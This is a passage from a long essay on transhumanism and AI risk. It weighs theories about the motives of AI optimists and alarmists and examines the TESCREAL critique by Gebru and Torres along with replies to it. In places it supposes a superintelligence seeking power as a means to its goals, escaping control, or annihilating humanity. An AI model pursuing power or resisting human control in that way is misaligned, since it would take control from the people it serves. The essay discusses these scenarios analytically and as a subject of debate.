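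Wood is right about the case itself but a little hard on the critics. People who have no time to study a subject must judge it partly by the reliability of those who talk about it, and a series of failed predicted dates is a reason to doubt the next one. But a critic who knows the better arguments and answers only the hype is making a mistake. Wood also doesn't measure how often enthusiasts put people off, which would take experiments.

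In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and researcher Grba (2025) rejects almost the whole subject. He associates ideas of AGI, superintelligence and the Singularity with "infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality", and is just as scornful of studies of existential risk. He also makes two arguments that don't depend on his view of the enthusiasts' psychology. First, he points out that many scientists doubt that intelligence is a kind of computation, which is a serious objection. Second, he sees no reason why software built to pursue one goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. This misses the usual argument for AI risk, in which a machine seeks power as a means to whatever goal it already has.

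Wood has a further explanation for such critics, which he calls the denial of the Singularity. Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity* draws on Ernest Becker's *The Denial of Death*, a book about how people use religion, art and philosophy to numb the dread of dying. Wood suggests that at least some critics feel a similar dread at the thought that superintelligence might wipe out humanity or make it unimportant. In his view, they want to hear that the idea is nonsense, so they welcome any argument that AI is only hype, that it is a technology like any other, that humanity has already survived "singularities" such as writing and the steam engine, or that someone can always unplug it. He suspects that some also want to believe the human mind is too special for a machine to match, because that leaves room for a soul that survives the body.

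Wood attributes enthusiasts' refusal to discuss the danger to a fear of death, and critics' refusal to discuss the Singularity to a fear of death or of human displacement. If nearly the same fear can produce opposite opinions, finding it in someone doesn't show which opinion is correct. A critic would probably also struggle to clear himself, since the theory would predict a calm denial of fear. Wood qualifies his claim with "at least some" and accepts that the argument for the Singularity "needs to stand up rationally and objectively". But he presents no interviews or surveys to show that either motive is common.

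### Hopeful and fearful millennialism

James Hughes, then a director of the World Transhumanist Association, looked for bias among both the hopeful and the fearful in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (Hughes, 2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited. He started from research on how culture affects people's views of risks such as handguns and nuclear power. He thought that contemplating human extinction brings out deeper biases, which he called millennial. Millennialism is the expectation that the present world will end, that a perfect one will replace it, and that a redeemer will raise up the righteous. Hughes found it among medieval French peasants and Chinese rebels, and also in revolutionary socialism and fascism, which claimed to rest on science or the nation rather than on prophecy.

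Hughes warned of four faults, according to the Mormon transhumanist Cannon (2008), in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*:

- Utopian optimism is expecting wonders without considering the risks.
- Apocalyptic pessimism is giving up on a good future in this world.
- Fatalist passivity is treating the outcome as settled, so that nobody needs to act.
- Exclusive messianism is leaving the rescue to a chosen few.

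Both confident and alarmed people can have these faults. A confident person who says nobody can stop technology is a kind of fatalist, and so is an alarmed person who says nobody can stop the catastrophe. Hughes regarded the Singularity Institute, which was already worried about AI, as messianic, because a small group there hoped to build the machine that would protect everyone else.

In the abstract of *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, Hughes objects to dismissing talk of new technologies as "ungrounded millennial hysteria" and proposes separating sound estimates of risk from their "psycho-cultural baggage". He also thought that millennial hopes could motivate people to do useful work. Separating the estimates from the baggage is difficult because the biases he describes can push an estimate in either direction. To know whether a particular futurist is too hopeful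 or too fearful, one already needs a good estimate of the danger.

Two years later Hughes (2010), in *Belief in Progress vs. Rational Uncertainty*, described transhumanists as torn between an Enlightenment faith in inevitable progress and a rational awareness that humanity might annihilate itself or regress. More recent research on the general public gives his approach some support. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reported on a study of people who expect the world to end, in which the form of their belief predicted whether they wanted to prevent or ignore threats such as climate change and AI. The study wasn't about transhumanists, but it suggests that an apocalyptic outlook can lead to either action or resignation.

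### "Superlative" futurism

Dale Carrico, a teacher of rhetoric and political theory, had a more hostile explanation. He argued that transhumanists had renamed three attributes of God. A table on his blog, Amor Mundi (2007), matches omniscience with superintelligence, omnipotence with "superlongevity" and perfect benevolence with "superabundance". He called this way of thinking superlative. In an essay on the IEET website, he compared it to how a child pictures God as an old man with a long beard to make an unimaginable God easier to believe in. He thought the passion behind the new terms still came from the religious ideas, even though the terms sound like engineering.

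Carrico (2013), in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, also distinguished progress from destiny. He used "progress" to mean political struggles over what people should do with technology, and "destiny" to mean the idea that technology is carrying everyone to a fixed end. This is a good criticism of anyone who treats a curve of computer performance as a guarantee, and it also applies to the "will of the universe" later invoked in effective accelerationism.

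Carrico's criticism works less well against superintelligence as a forecast, because an AI doesn't need to know everything to think better than people do. The transhumanist blogger Michael Anissimov didn't mind Carrico's description, and called the three "super" goals "a perfect summary of what we want and need". Carrico replied in *Achievement of Superlative Futurology* (2009) that they weren't the sort of thing anyone could achieve. He also wrote on Amor Mundi (2009) that the "proper questions" were what made such aims so desirable and plausible to people in these subcultures. Those questions are interesting, but answering them wouldn't show whether the aims are possible or the machines are dangerous.

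Replying as a religious transhumanist, Cannon (2009) agreed in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies* that superlative thinking was nonsensical and harmful in practice, but denied that transhumanism depended on it.

A commenter called "Utilitarian" gave a more general reply on Carrico's blog around 2007. He agreed that Singularitarians had some of the motives of religious believers, but pointed out that the motives behind homeopathy and antibiotics are also similar, so someone still has to examine the substance of the claims. Sick people take both to get well, but only antibiotics cure infections. Carrico replied that he wouldn't discuss whether superintelligence was feasible until its advocates knew what "intelligent" meant. That was a poor reason to wait, because people can check whether a machine proves theorems or writes working programs without first agreeing on a definition.

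A third participant made a better point for Carrico's side by arguing that nobody within the movement was analysing the substance impartially. "Utilitarian" answered that the movement's leading figures often criticised one another and that he could not identify a single guru. He conceded that Goertzel and another AI entrepreneur, Peter Voss, had for years been "visibly miscalibrated" about how soon they would succeed. As a remedy, he proposed paying for a professional survey of AI researchers' opinions, as climate scientists had done with experts on global warming.

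### Comparisons with religion

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), the religion scholar Robert Geraci studied the resemblance in more detail. He identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation from the world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil. In these books, the limits of the body, including slow learning and death, take the place of sin. Heaven is a virtual world, the purified bodies are uploaded minds, and the dead return as detailed simulations. Moravec and Kurzweil expect evolution and advances in computing to bring all this about, without any need for God.

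Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, thinks that culture affects which future seems natural. He contrasts these books with attitudes in Japan, where Shinto and Buddhism make it easier to see objects as sacred. When industrial robots were new there, factories often had Shinto priests perform a ritual when the machines arrived. Japanese writers had less need of a story in which people escape into machines, and tended to welcome robots as partners. This comparison is some evidence that the confident vision is partly inherited from culture, but it doesn't show that the vision is wrong. Geraci wrote that the promises matter "whether or not they are plausible" because they influence public discussion and funding.

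Geraci went further in *Engineering Prophecies* (2018), arguing that the religious parallels do make superintelligence and robot immortality less likely, since no apocalyptic vision has ever come true. This is a stronger argument than pointing to motives, because it appeals to a track record. But the result depends on what one compares the forecast with. Religious prophecies of the end have all failed so far, while some technological forecasts that once sounded absurd have come true. Geraci granted that progress in computing, unlike a religious vision, can be measured. He was still sceptical, and joked about the distance between godlike machines and Kurzweil's job at Google, which was to suggest quick replies to emails. Within eight years AI systems were producing proofs at the frontier of mathematics. His doubts about the machines' abilities now look misplaced, but nothing since then has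 shown that they will make anyone immortal.

The comparison is still popular. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, uses Geraci's work to describe a "dream" in which technology repairs a broken world and frees the mind from the body.

The comparison with religion fits people who are alarmed about AI just as well as it fits the optimists. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* links Kurzweil with the rapture and Yudkowsky with the day of judgment. In 2010 a LessWrong member suggested something like a hell, in which a future superintelligence might punish simulated copies of people who had known it was possible and had not helped to create it. Some members were distressed, others noticed the likeness to Pascal's wager, and Yudkowsky banned the topic. If resembling a religion counted against a forecast, it would count against forecasts of both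 paradise and catastrophe. That would favor people who expect nothing much to happen, even if they had given no evidence about AI.

### What a motive can show

Writers alarmed about AI also attribute their opponents' views to motives. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) collected insults that critics had aimed at people who worry about AI, among them "crypto-religious" and "paranoid". He then suggested that AI researchers play down the danger because their careers, funding and stock options depend on unrestricted development, or because the prospect of superintelligence threatens their self-worth. He called the most extreme of them deniers, comparing them to people who deny climate change. That analogy requires a scientific consensus. He relied on the consensus of the "AI Safety community" and described most AI researchers as the wrong experts. But people usually join that community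 because they already think AI is dangerous, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among climate scientists.

The more useful part of his paper sorts the objections themselves into six groups and answers them. The belief that a superintelligence would be benevolent, or that people could always switch it off, is true or false regardless of the believer's financial interests. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* makes the same point about feelings, which don't affect whether a claim about existential risk is true but matter a great deal for getting people to act on it.

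Motives matter when the public has to take someone's word. Yampolskiy mentions the tobacco companies that assured people for years that cigarettes were safe. Smokers couldn't run their own trials, so the companies' interest in the answer was a good reason to distrust them. The same is true of an AI company that describes tests on a system nobody else can examine. Kurzweil's argument that people will merge with AI is different because he has published it, and anyone can look for gaps. A strong motive is a reason to check an argument more carefully, especially for evidence the writer left out, but it doesn't show whether the argument is wrong.

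People can find alarm about AI rewarding. In 1996 Peter McCluskey found the idea of a sudden takeoff energising because one person might determine its outcome. Maisonneuve (2010) reported that Yudkowsky's "worrier ethos, or at least its rhetoric", had spread to others interested in the Singularity. In the thread on Carrico's blog, a hostile commenter recalled that in 2004 a man close to the Singularity Institute reproached himself on the SL4 list for nearly destroying the world the previous Christmas while trying to program an AI at home. According to the commenter, nobody on the list seemed to find this outrageous. The story relies on an opponent's memory, but it shows how a confession of recklessness can also be a boast. The commenter also quoted Bertrand Russell, who thought that fanatics enjoy "a cosy feeling of cooperation".

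Since then, people have been able to make careers out of alarm too. Cremer and Kemp complain that one "techno-utopian approach", with values that most people don't share, dominates the academic study of existential risk. A young researcher who wants a job in the field has a reason to adopt its assumptions. So if social rewards discredit confidence, they also discredit alarm. Alarm can still be sincere. Yudkowsky lost his standing as someone about to build an AI when he changed his mind, and he has described how his technophile upbringing made the change harder.

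### How to tell reasoning from habit

The most direct test of Wood's theory of complacency would compare how much risk people are willing to accept with how large they think it is. Being old or ill can justify accepting more risk, but it is no reason to think that a superintelligence is more likely to be friendly. If transhumanists who badly want to live longer were more willing to gamble but gave the same odds of catastrophe as everyone else, they would be reasoning much as Bostrom does. If they also gave lower odds, that would suggest wishful thinking but not prove it, because people who already think AI is safe may find it easier to hope that it will extend their lives. Researchers could avoid this problem by showing some people encouraging news about treatments for ageing and then asking everyone for the odds. The news should affect how long people are prepared to wait, but it should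 hardly change their estimate of what a superintelligence would do to humanity.

Another test is whether people change their views when the facts they relied on change, and More partly passes it. He accepted part of Wood's criticism of his probabilities, and he later became less hopeful about the speed of progress, an uncomfortable conclusion for someone who wants to live long enough to benefit. Yudkowsky failed the test in 1998, when he admitted that changing the odds hardly affected his dedication to the Singularity, so his dedication didn't come from the odds.

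Kurzweil is a harder case. In 2014 he was calm partly because he thought human-level AI was still fifteen years away. By 2024 only five of those years remained, and he was still optimistic. He could answer that researchers had used the time well, and he does praise the Asilomar principles. But if having fifteen years was a reason for confidence, having only five should have reduced his confidence unless safety work had kept pace, which he would need to show.

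The same test applies to people who are alarmed about AI. Around 2010 some of them relied on the argument about random minds, and they now rely on one about training methods. The newer argument is better, and a conclusion can be true even if the first reasons for it were poor. But when people keep a conclusion after changing their reasons for it, it is fair to ask what result would have made them less worried.

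People can properly judge what a result would mean for their estimate of AI risk only before they see it. After the experiments with insecure code, for example, people alarmed about AI could point to the damage, while those who were confident could point to its repair. Anyone who had written down beforehand what each finding would mean would have had less freedom to choose which one to emphasize.

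Agreement within a group is also stronger evidence if members are free to disagree. A thousand people on a forum that bans dissent provide little more evidence than the few who set its rules, because anyone who changed their mind would have left or kept quiet. The best evidence would come from asking the same transhumanists for their estimates of AI risk every year, including those who leave the movement. The old membership surveys didn't do this, and nobody seems to have done it since.

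## Are the optimists and the alarmists one movement?

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that the people racing to build superintelligence and the people warning about it belong to one movement and want much the same future. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the DAIR research institute after losing her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Torres is a philosopher who was part of the movement from 2009 to 2019 and then turned against it. In 2023 they began using the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies, and in April 2024 the journal *First Monday* published their paper on the "TESCREAL bundle". If they are right, the difference between confident and alarmed transhumanists matters much less than it seems.

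### The seven ideologies

The letters in TESCREAL stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmism, which Goertzel set out in a manifesto, adds settling space and re-engineering the universe to the usual transhumanist aims. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. Longtermists think effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics, and some think these effects outweigh almost everything else.

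In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres explained that the acronym began as shorthand. They wanted to describe influential people in AI and kept having to list each person's affiliations. Bostrom, for example, is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects the Singularity, has close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism.

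Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and thinks longtermism ties its themes together. By one estimate Torres cites, 10^58 people could live in the part of the universe humanity can reach, while 1.3 billion people live in poverty today. If each of those future lives counts as much as a present one, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10^49 is worth as much as saving a billion people. Torres thinks this arithmetic explains why longtermists are preoccupied with AGI and treat the harm AI companies do now as minor.

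On this account, accelerationists and "doomers" both look forward to digital immortals spreading through space, and disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres as saying that effective accelerationists and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

The thesis combines a historical claim that the seven ideologies share origins in eugenics, a moral claim that their present-day followers share the guilt, and a causal claim that the bundle drives the race to build AGI. Any of these could be true without the others.

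### Descent from eugenics

Eugenicists in the early twentieth century tried to change populations by getting people with traits they admired to have more children and others to have fewer. Gebru and Torres describe a second wave, which began in the 1970s when genetic engineering arrived and seemed to offer faster results than breeding. They connect transhumanism to both waves. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, as Globaia notes in a guide to the paper. Early transhumanists wanted to transcend the human species, not just perfect it, which Torres calls "eugenics on steroids" in Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025). The theologian Oliver Dürr also argues, in *Transhumanism*, that transhumanism descends from eugenics.

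This part of the history is accurate, and transhumanists have not hidden it. In his history of the movement, Bostrom credits Huxley with the word "transhumanism". In his 2002 paper on existential risk, he lists "dysgenic pressures" among the ways humanity might fall short of its potential. This is the old eugenic worry that less intelligent people will have more children, though Bostrom expected other developments to overtake it.

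Descent from transhumanism is harder to trace in the rest of the acronym. Effective altruism grew largely out of arguments about famine and charity, and the rationalists drew on the psychology of bias. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru said that the second half of the bundle "does not have to be transhumanist" and suggested that the common thread was maximising some kind of utility. Torres agreed that utilitarianism had been hugely influential, but pointed out that someone can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian.

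The remaining links between the groups in the TESCREAL bundle are shared people and money. Gebru said the acronym groups them together because their members "all go to the same conferences" and take part in one another's movements. This is a good reason for a historian to study them together, but it doesn't show that members of one group share the others' beliefs. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said, "I've never in my life met a cosmist".

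The moral claim is more serious. Gebru and Torres argue that the racism, ableism and other prejudices of the old eugenicists remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that the systems these people produce harm marginalised groups as a result. Some of the evidence is ugly. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1996 message to the Extropians' list that asserted that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Torres also objects that leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, a political scientist known for his claims about race and intelligence.

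These examples are evidence about the people who wrote them, but showing that such attitudes are widespread would require comparing the movement with other groups. Torres describes an early article on the subject as a catalogue of "egregious and shocking instances", and anyone who looks for the worst statements in a large group will find some.

AI systems can also be harmful without having intellectual roots in eugenics. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru herself tested commercial face-analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The worst product misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women about 35% of the time, while none had an error rate above 1% for lighter-skinned men. Companies sold these narrow products for ordinary commercial reasons, and unrepresentative data probably explains most of the errors.

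Most transhumanists also differ from the old eugenicists in wanting individuals to choose their own enhancements. The worst eugenicists sterilised and killed people against their will. Torres replies that this "liberal eugenics" would restrict freedom in practice. That could well happen if, for example, children fell behind because their parents refused to enhance them. This is a reasonable objection to human enhancement, but it has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would kill people.

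Tracing intellectual ancestry can also embarrass almost anyone. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applied the method to the critics. One commenter took its argument to be that ideas which now seem left-wing to opponents of technology have often belonged to the right. The commenter conceded that the post worked better as "a bit of a sophisticated troll".

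The *First Monday* paper has a better argument that doesn't depend on intellectual ancestry. Engineers test a bridge or a medical device against what it is meant to do, but AGI has no defined purpose, so Gebru and Torres hold that nobody can properly test whether it is safe. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* points out that even the companies building AGI don't agree on what it is. Testers can still check a general system for particular dangers, such as whether it helps people make weapons, but they can't list everything it might do. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, a preference Max More shares.

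### Did these ideologies start the AI race?

Torres makes the causal claim in its strongest form in *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), writing that founders started the AI companies to bring about a "cosmic posthuman utopia" rather than to make a profit, and that every major company in the race "directly emerged" from the movement.

There is good evidence for part of this. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had worked for Goertzel and suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to him. In 2010 Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis approached Peter Thiel through the Singularity Institute's annual conference, and Thiel became an early investor. Elon Musk also invested, then co-founded OpenAI in 2015, after Google bought DeepMind. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Its early backers included Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective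 altruist who invested about $500 million before his conviction for fraud. Sam Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

So people in the bundle probably helped start the race earlier, and some of them did it by warning about the result. But Altman's remark also shows that influence is poor evidence of aims. Yudkowsky had been alarmed for more than a decade when OpenAI started, and he now wants governments to stop companies like it.

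The claim that every major AI company emerged from the movement goes too far. Google, Microsoft and Meta were large businesses before they took up AGI, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Huawei also compete. Deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, also came from outside the movement. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent decades developing it, and Gebru says neither belonged to the TESCREAL bundle. She describes a later "merger" between deep-learning researchers and the movement. The philosopher Seth Lazar has complained that the TESCREAL account leaves out many strands in the history of AI.

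Torres accepts that profit has become a significant motive since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. This matters for anyone who wants to stop the race, because the ideology that helped start it may not be what keeps it going. Even if everyone at the leading companies gave up transhumanism, their investors would still want a return and governments would still fear falling behind.

Musk is the hardest person to place. Gebru thinks he has been perfectly consistent, warning of an apocalypse whenever someone else controls the leading AI company. She said that he signed the 2023 pause letter and announced his own company, xAI, the next day. But he had registered xAI in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared, which supports her suspicion even more strongly. Musk is good evidence that one person can spread alarm and join the race to build AI, but that doesn't mean the letter's other signatories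 had the same motive.

### What Yudkowsky wants after a ban

In October 2025, Torres applied the thesis to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a review for Truthdig, *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. Torres accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of concealing what they want. They ask readers to help prevent human extinction, but according to Torres they don't mind if *Homo sapiens* disappears, as long as better beings replace it.

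The argument depends on two meanings of "extinction". "Terminal extinction" means that our species dies out, whether or not it leaves posthuman descendants. "Final extinction" means that it dies out and leaves none. Torres thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares count posthumans as part of humanity and care only about preventing final extinction.

Most of the evidence comes from Yudkowsky's conversations. He told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he didn't mind being replaced by a better organism, but was "concerned that the organism won't be better". He told the successionist Daniel Faggella that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that care about each other and have fun, he would "ultimately make that trade-off", but added that people don't face this choice. In another conversation he imagined clearing humans off the Earth and leaving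 it as a park. Torres also cites a 2024 report in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that never building smarter-than-human systems would be "tragic".

Torres has found that Yudkowsky's answer to Faggella is close to his 1996 view, when he could accept the end of humanity if human lives had no objective meaning. The difference is that he now requires the successors to be kind to one another and enjoy themselves. Many readers of the book would want to know this, because someone who joins his campaign out of love for the human species as it is may not share his hopes for what comes afterwards.

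The review overstates its case elsewhere too. It says that Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence "ASAP", although Yudkowsky wants a worldwide ban and would rather make humans smarter first. It treats his remarks as the outlook of both men but quotes nothing similar from Soares. In the passage about the park, Yudkowsky also sees a case for letting people who are already alive choose "eternal youth and no brain upgrades", though he doubts whether it would be ethical to have unenhanced children once enhanced ones are possible. Torres is right to call this eugenics, but it describes people living for as long as they like while later generations become something else. Torres writes that "the outcome is the same either way", with or without control of the superintelligence, but it would be different for the eight billion people now alive.

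Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably annihilate everyone, though Torres doesn't think superintelligence is close. They disagree about whether control is possible. Torres quotes Roman Yampolskiy, who compares keeping a self-modifying AI safe forever to building a perpetual motion machine. The comparison assumes too much, because known laws of physics rule out perpetual motion and nobody has proved a similar law about AI. As Bostrom argued in 1997, a machine that can rewrite itself has a reason to preserve its final goal. If its makers somehow got the goal right, that tendency would help them keep it safe.

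Since Torres thinks superintelligence is impossible to control, the review calls for a permanent ban on it. Torres and Yudkowsky both want to stop the companies now, while the accelerationists want them to hurry. But Yudkowsky agrees with the accelerationists that superintelligence should be built someday. Which of these agreements matters more depends partly on whether superintelligence is five years away or a hundred.

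### Brennan's reply

Ozy Brennan's essay *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, in the magazine *Asterisk*, begins by granting the label some use. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Marc Andreessen thinks that people who push for delay have blood on their hands. Yet Brennan thinks both men assume that human minds aren't special, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. An outsider who reads Andreessen or Yudkowsky without knowing about transhumanism may miss assumptions that the writers no longer notice.

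The comparison probably fits Guillaume Verdon better than Andreessen, who described AI as code that people own and control. But it explains how the bundle can be real without being an organised group with a shared programme. Brennan complains that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist may accept the arguments about dangerous AI and reject transhumanism, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies.

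Brennan also answers Torres's charge that these beliefs make people dangerous. Torres argues that if the end is paradise, almost any means could seem justified, and cites thought experiments such as Yudkowsky's claim that it is better to torture one person for fifty years than to let an unimaginable number of people get dust specks in their eyes. Brennan replies that moral philosophy is full of repugnant puzzles, which philosophers use to find where principles and intuitions conflict. Effective altruists and rationalists are unusual because they act on some of the conclusions, and Brennan admits that this is the source of the danger. They talk of "getting off the crazy train" before an argument leads them to something monstrous, but they struggle to find a principled point at which to stop.

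Brennan and Gebru also disagree about how much the case for alarm relies on tiny probabilities. Gebru recalls someone telling her, more than a decade ago, that even a minuscule chance of a hostile superintelligence should come before everything else, because so many future people were at stake. Brennan says that hardly anyone reorganises their life around a one-in-a-billion chance, and that people who fear AI generally expect it soon. Both can be right, because counting future people does make tiny risks outweigh present lives, but someone who puts the risk from superintelligence at 10% has enough reason to worry without counting future people.

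Brennan sees the dispute between Torres and the longtermists as mostly about facts. People who expect AI to cause extinction within thirty years will worry about AI, while those who don't will worry more about climate change. Longtermism could even strengthen the case for acting on climate change. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause extinction at one in a thousand, and Brennan suggests that a longtermist who saw no larger risks might seriously consider a temporary ban on flying.

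The essay ends by criticising Torres, who has called for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan answers that for most of history only half of children lived to fifteen, compared with 96% today, and that premature babies depend on machines. Torres also condemned Yudkowsky for supporting a treaty that allows military strikes, and Brennan asks how Torres would enforce a moratorium without any threat of force. The question is fair, and it is harder to avoid now that Torres favours a permanent ban. But even if Torres is wrong about economic growth, the claim about who founded the AI companies could still be right.

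### Wood's charge of "contractionism"

In the interview *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, R.U. Sirius, a writer with long-standing links to transhumanism, asked Torres whether many people really accept the whole TESCREAL bundle. The interview prompted David Wood to write *Against Contractionism* for Mindplex. Wood uses "contractionism" to mean reducing a varied set of ideas and people to one crude label. He compares it to insisting that a random atheist is as murderous as Stalin, or to the joke that everyone from Aberdeen is mean with money.

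Wood offers himself as a counterexample: "I'm a T but not an L," meaning a transhumanist but not a longtermist. He oversaw staff in Silicon Valley as an executive at the smartphone software company Symbian. Longtermists often point out that killing everyone would destroy humanity's future, while killing 90% of people would not. Wood grants that this may be correct in theory but thinks it is no reason to neglect people alive now. He doubts that such considerations guide the daily decisions of many people who build technology.

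One counterexample doesn't refute the thesis, because a careful supporter doesn't claim that all transhumanists are longtermists. According to Globaia's guide to the paper, not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all the views. Wood is also closer to the bundle than he suggests. In the same article, he describes a choice between utopia and apocalypse that Torres would recognise, writing that technology will bring either global destruction or a "paradise-like sustainable superabundance", and that the outcome depends on the spread of transhumanism.

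Even so, Wood shows that someone can want that future and still put present people first, which is hard to reconcile with Torres's account of longtermism. He prefers to criticise particular faults wherever they occur, and lists contractionism, accelerationism, successionism, hype and "anti-politics", the belief that politics always makes things worse. Unlike the TESCREAL label, his list does not imply that a person with one of these faults has the others, but it is less useful for explaining how the groups came to know one another. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh went further, calling the TESCREAL thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles.

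### The label in 2026

In 2024 Torres used the acronym for seven ideologies, but has since broadened it in *The Media Is Failing Us* to mean "the dominant, orthodox worldview within Silicon Valley". The article lists seven questions that Torres thinks any journalist covering superintelligence should be able to answer. Torres also complains that news organisations keep giving a platform to members of the movement, including Bostrom and Soares. The wider definition is harder to test. A critic could check whether an engineer is a cosmist, but it is much less clear how to show that someone doesn't share the worldview of Silicon Valley.

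In *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), Torres argues that the aims of AI safety, "as traditionally conceived", broadly favour human extinction. Torres interprets Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe as anything that prevents a posthuman utopia. Alignment researchers try to stop AI from causing such a catastrophe, so Torres reasons that an "aligned" AI must be one that brings the utopia about.

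The first step of the argument leaves out annihilation, which Bostrom's definition also covers, and the last step doesn't follow. An AI that followed instructions and killed nobody would leave people free to become posthuman or to refuse. A researcher can work on such a system without wanting anyone to have descendants made of software.

In *Humor and Dread* (2026), Torres reports talks with about fifteen academics and activists on founding an "anti-TESCREAL institute".

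Others have made the same criticism under a different name. Nathalie Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, reports that some of her colleagues in civil society find the acronym off-putting. She writes of an "AI cult" instead, and treats it as one of two parts of what she calls technofascism. The other is the Dark Enlightenment, an anti-democratic movement that admires rule by chief executives. Until 2025 she thought the ideas too absurd to debate, but she changed her mind because "the kooks are now in power". Her main example is Musk, whose company SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026 partly on the promise of superintelligence.

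Maréchal has good reason to be interested in strange beliefs when people who hold them control so much money, but her description of the beliefs is less reliable. She defines AGI and superintelligence as "sentent, omniscient and omnipotent", which makes them sound impossible, but a machine could outperform people without being any of these. She also gives the cult a single objective, to automate away human labour and replace democracy with rule by oligarchs. Some billionaires may want this, but the people trying to stop them from building AGI don't.

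Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, calls the same outlook "the ideology of technological salvation". In his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, he argues that much of the future it promises is bad science, including cities on Mars, where the soil is toxic and the radiation is severe. Lawfare compares Becker's subjects to the alchemists who won the support of the emperor Rudolf II, with AGI replacing the philosopher's stone as the means of living forever and raising the dead. But showing that people won't live on Mars doesn't show that AI will stay weaker than people, so the forecasts need separate tests even though they come from the same circle.

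Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who edited the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom, has written a reply to Becker. Anyone who defines the bundle by the people its movements share would include Ćirković because he worked with Bostrom.

The acronym has also reached religious conservatives. *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith* (Sammons, 2026), published in the Catholic magazine *Crisis*, presents TESCREAL to readers as a new religion that imitates their own.

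### People who fear AI without being transhumanists

Hinton and Bengio are the hardest cases for the claim that alarm about AI belongs to the bundle. Torres recalls people in the movement struggling for years to persuade them to take superintelligence seriously. Both went public with their fears in 2023, after language models had improved much faster than they expected. Gebru suggests that Bengio changed his mind after talking to Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and links Hinton's change to his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. She may be right that these conversations mattered, but if everyone the movement persuades becomes part of it, no convert could ever count as evidence that its arguments appeal to outsiders.

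Bill Joy was already alarmed in 2000, and he rejected the transhumanist future altogether. Pope Leo also rejects it. Front Porch Republic's *A Much-Needed Reaction to The Dark Enlightenment* (2026) quotes him asking people to accept human limits and weakness "without considering them an error to be corrected". In that passage he worries about false promises and neglected populations rather than extinction, so he criticizes the ambitions for AI without being alarmed in Yudkowsky's sense. Torres criticizes those ambitions and is also alarmed in that sense.

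In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signers included Hinton, Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Prince Harry. The institute has close ties to the movement, but it is unlikely that all the signers hope for digital descendants. The statement allows for building superintelligence later, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's report does, so supporting a conditional ban is not enough to show that someone is a transhumanist.

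The TESCREAL label is most useful for explaining why so many founders, donors and critics of AI companies knew one another, and why they found it natural to argue about the next billion years. It is much less useful for predicting whether a particular person wants superintelligence now, later or never, or what that person thinks should happen to people who would rather stay human.

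## Does the link with transhumanism change how people see AI safety advocates?

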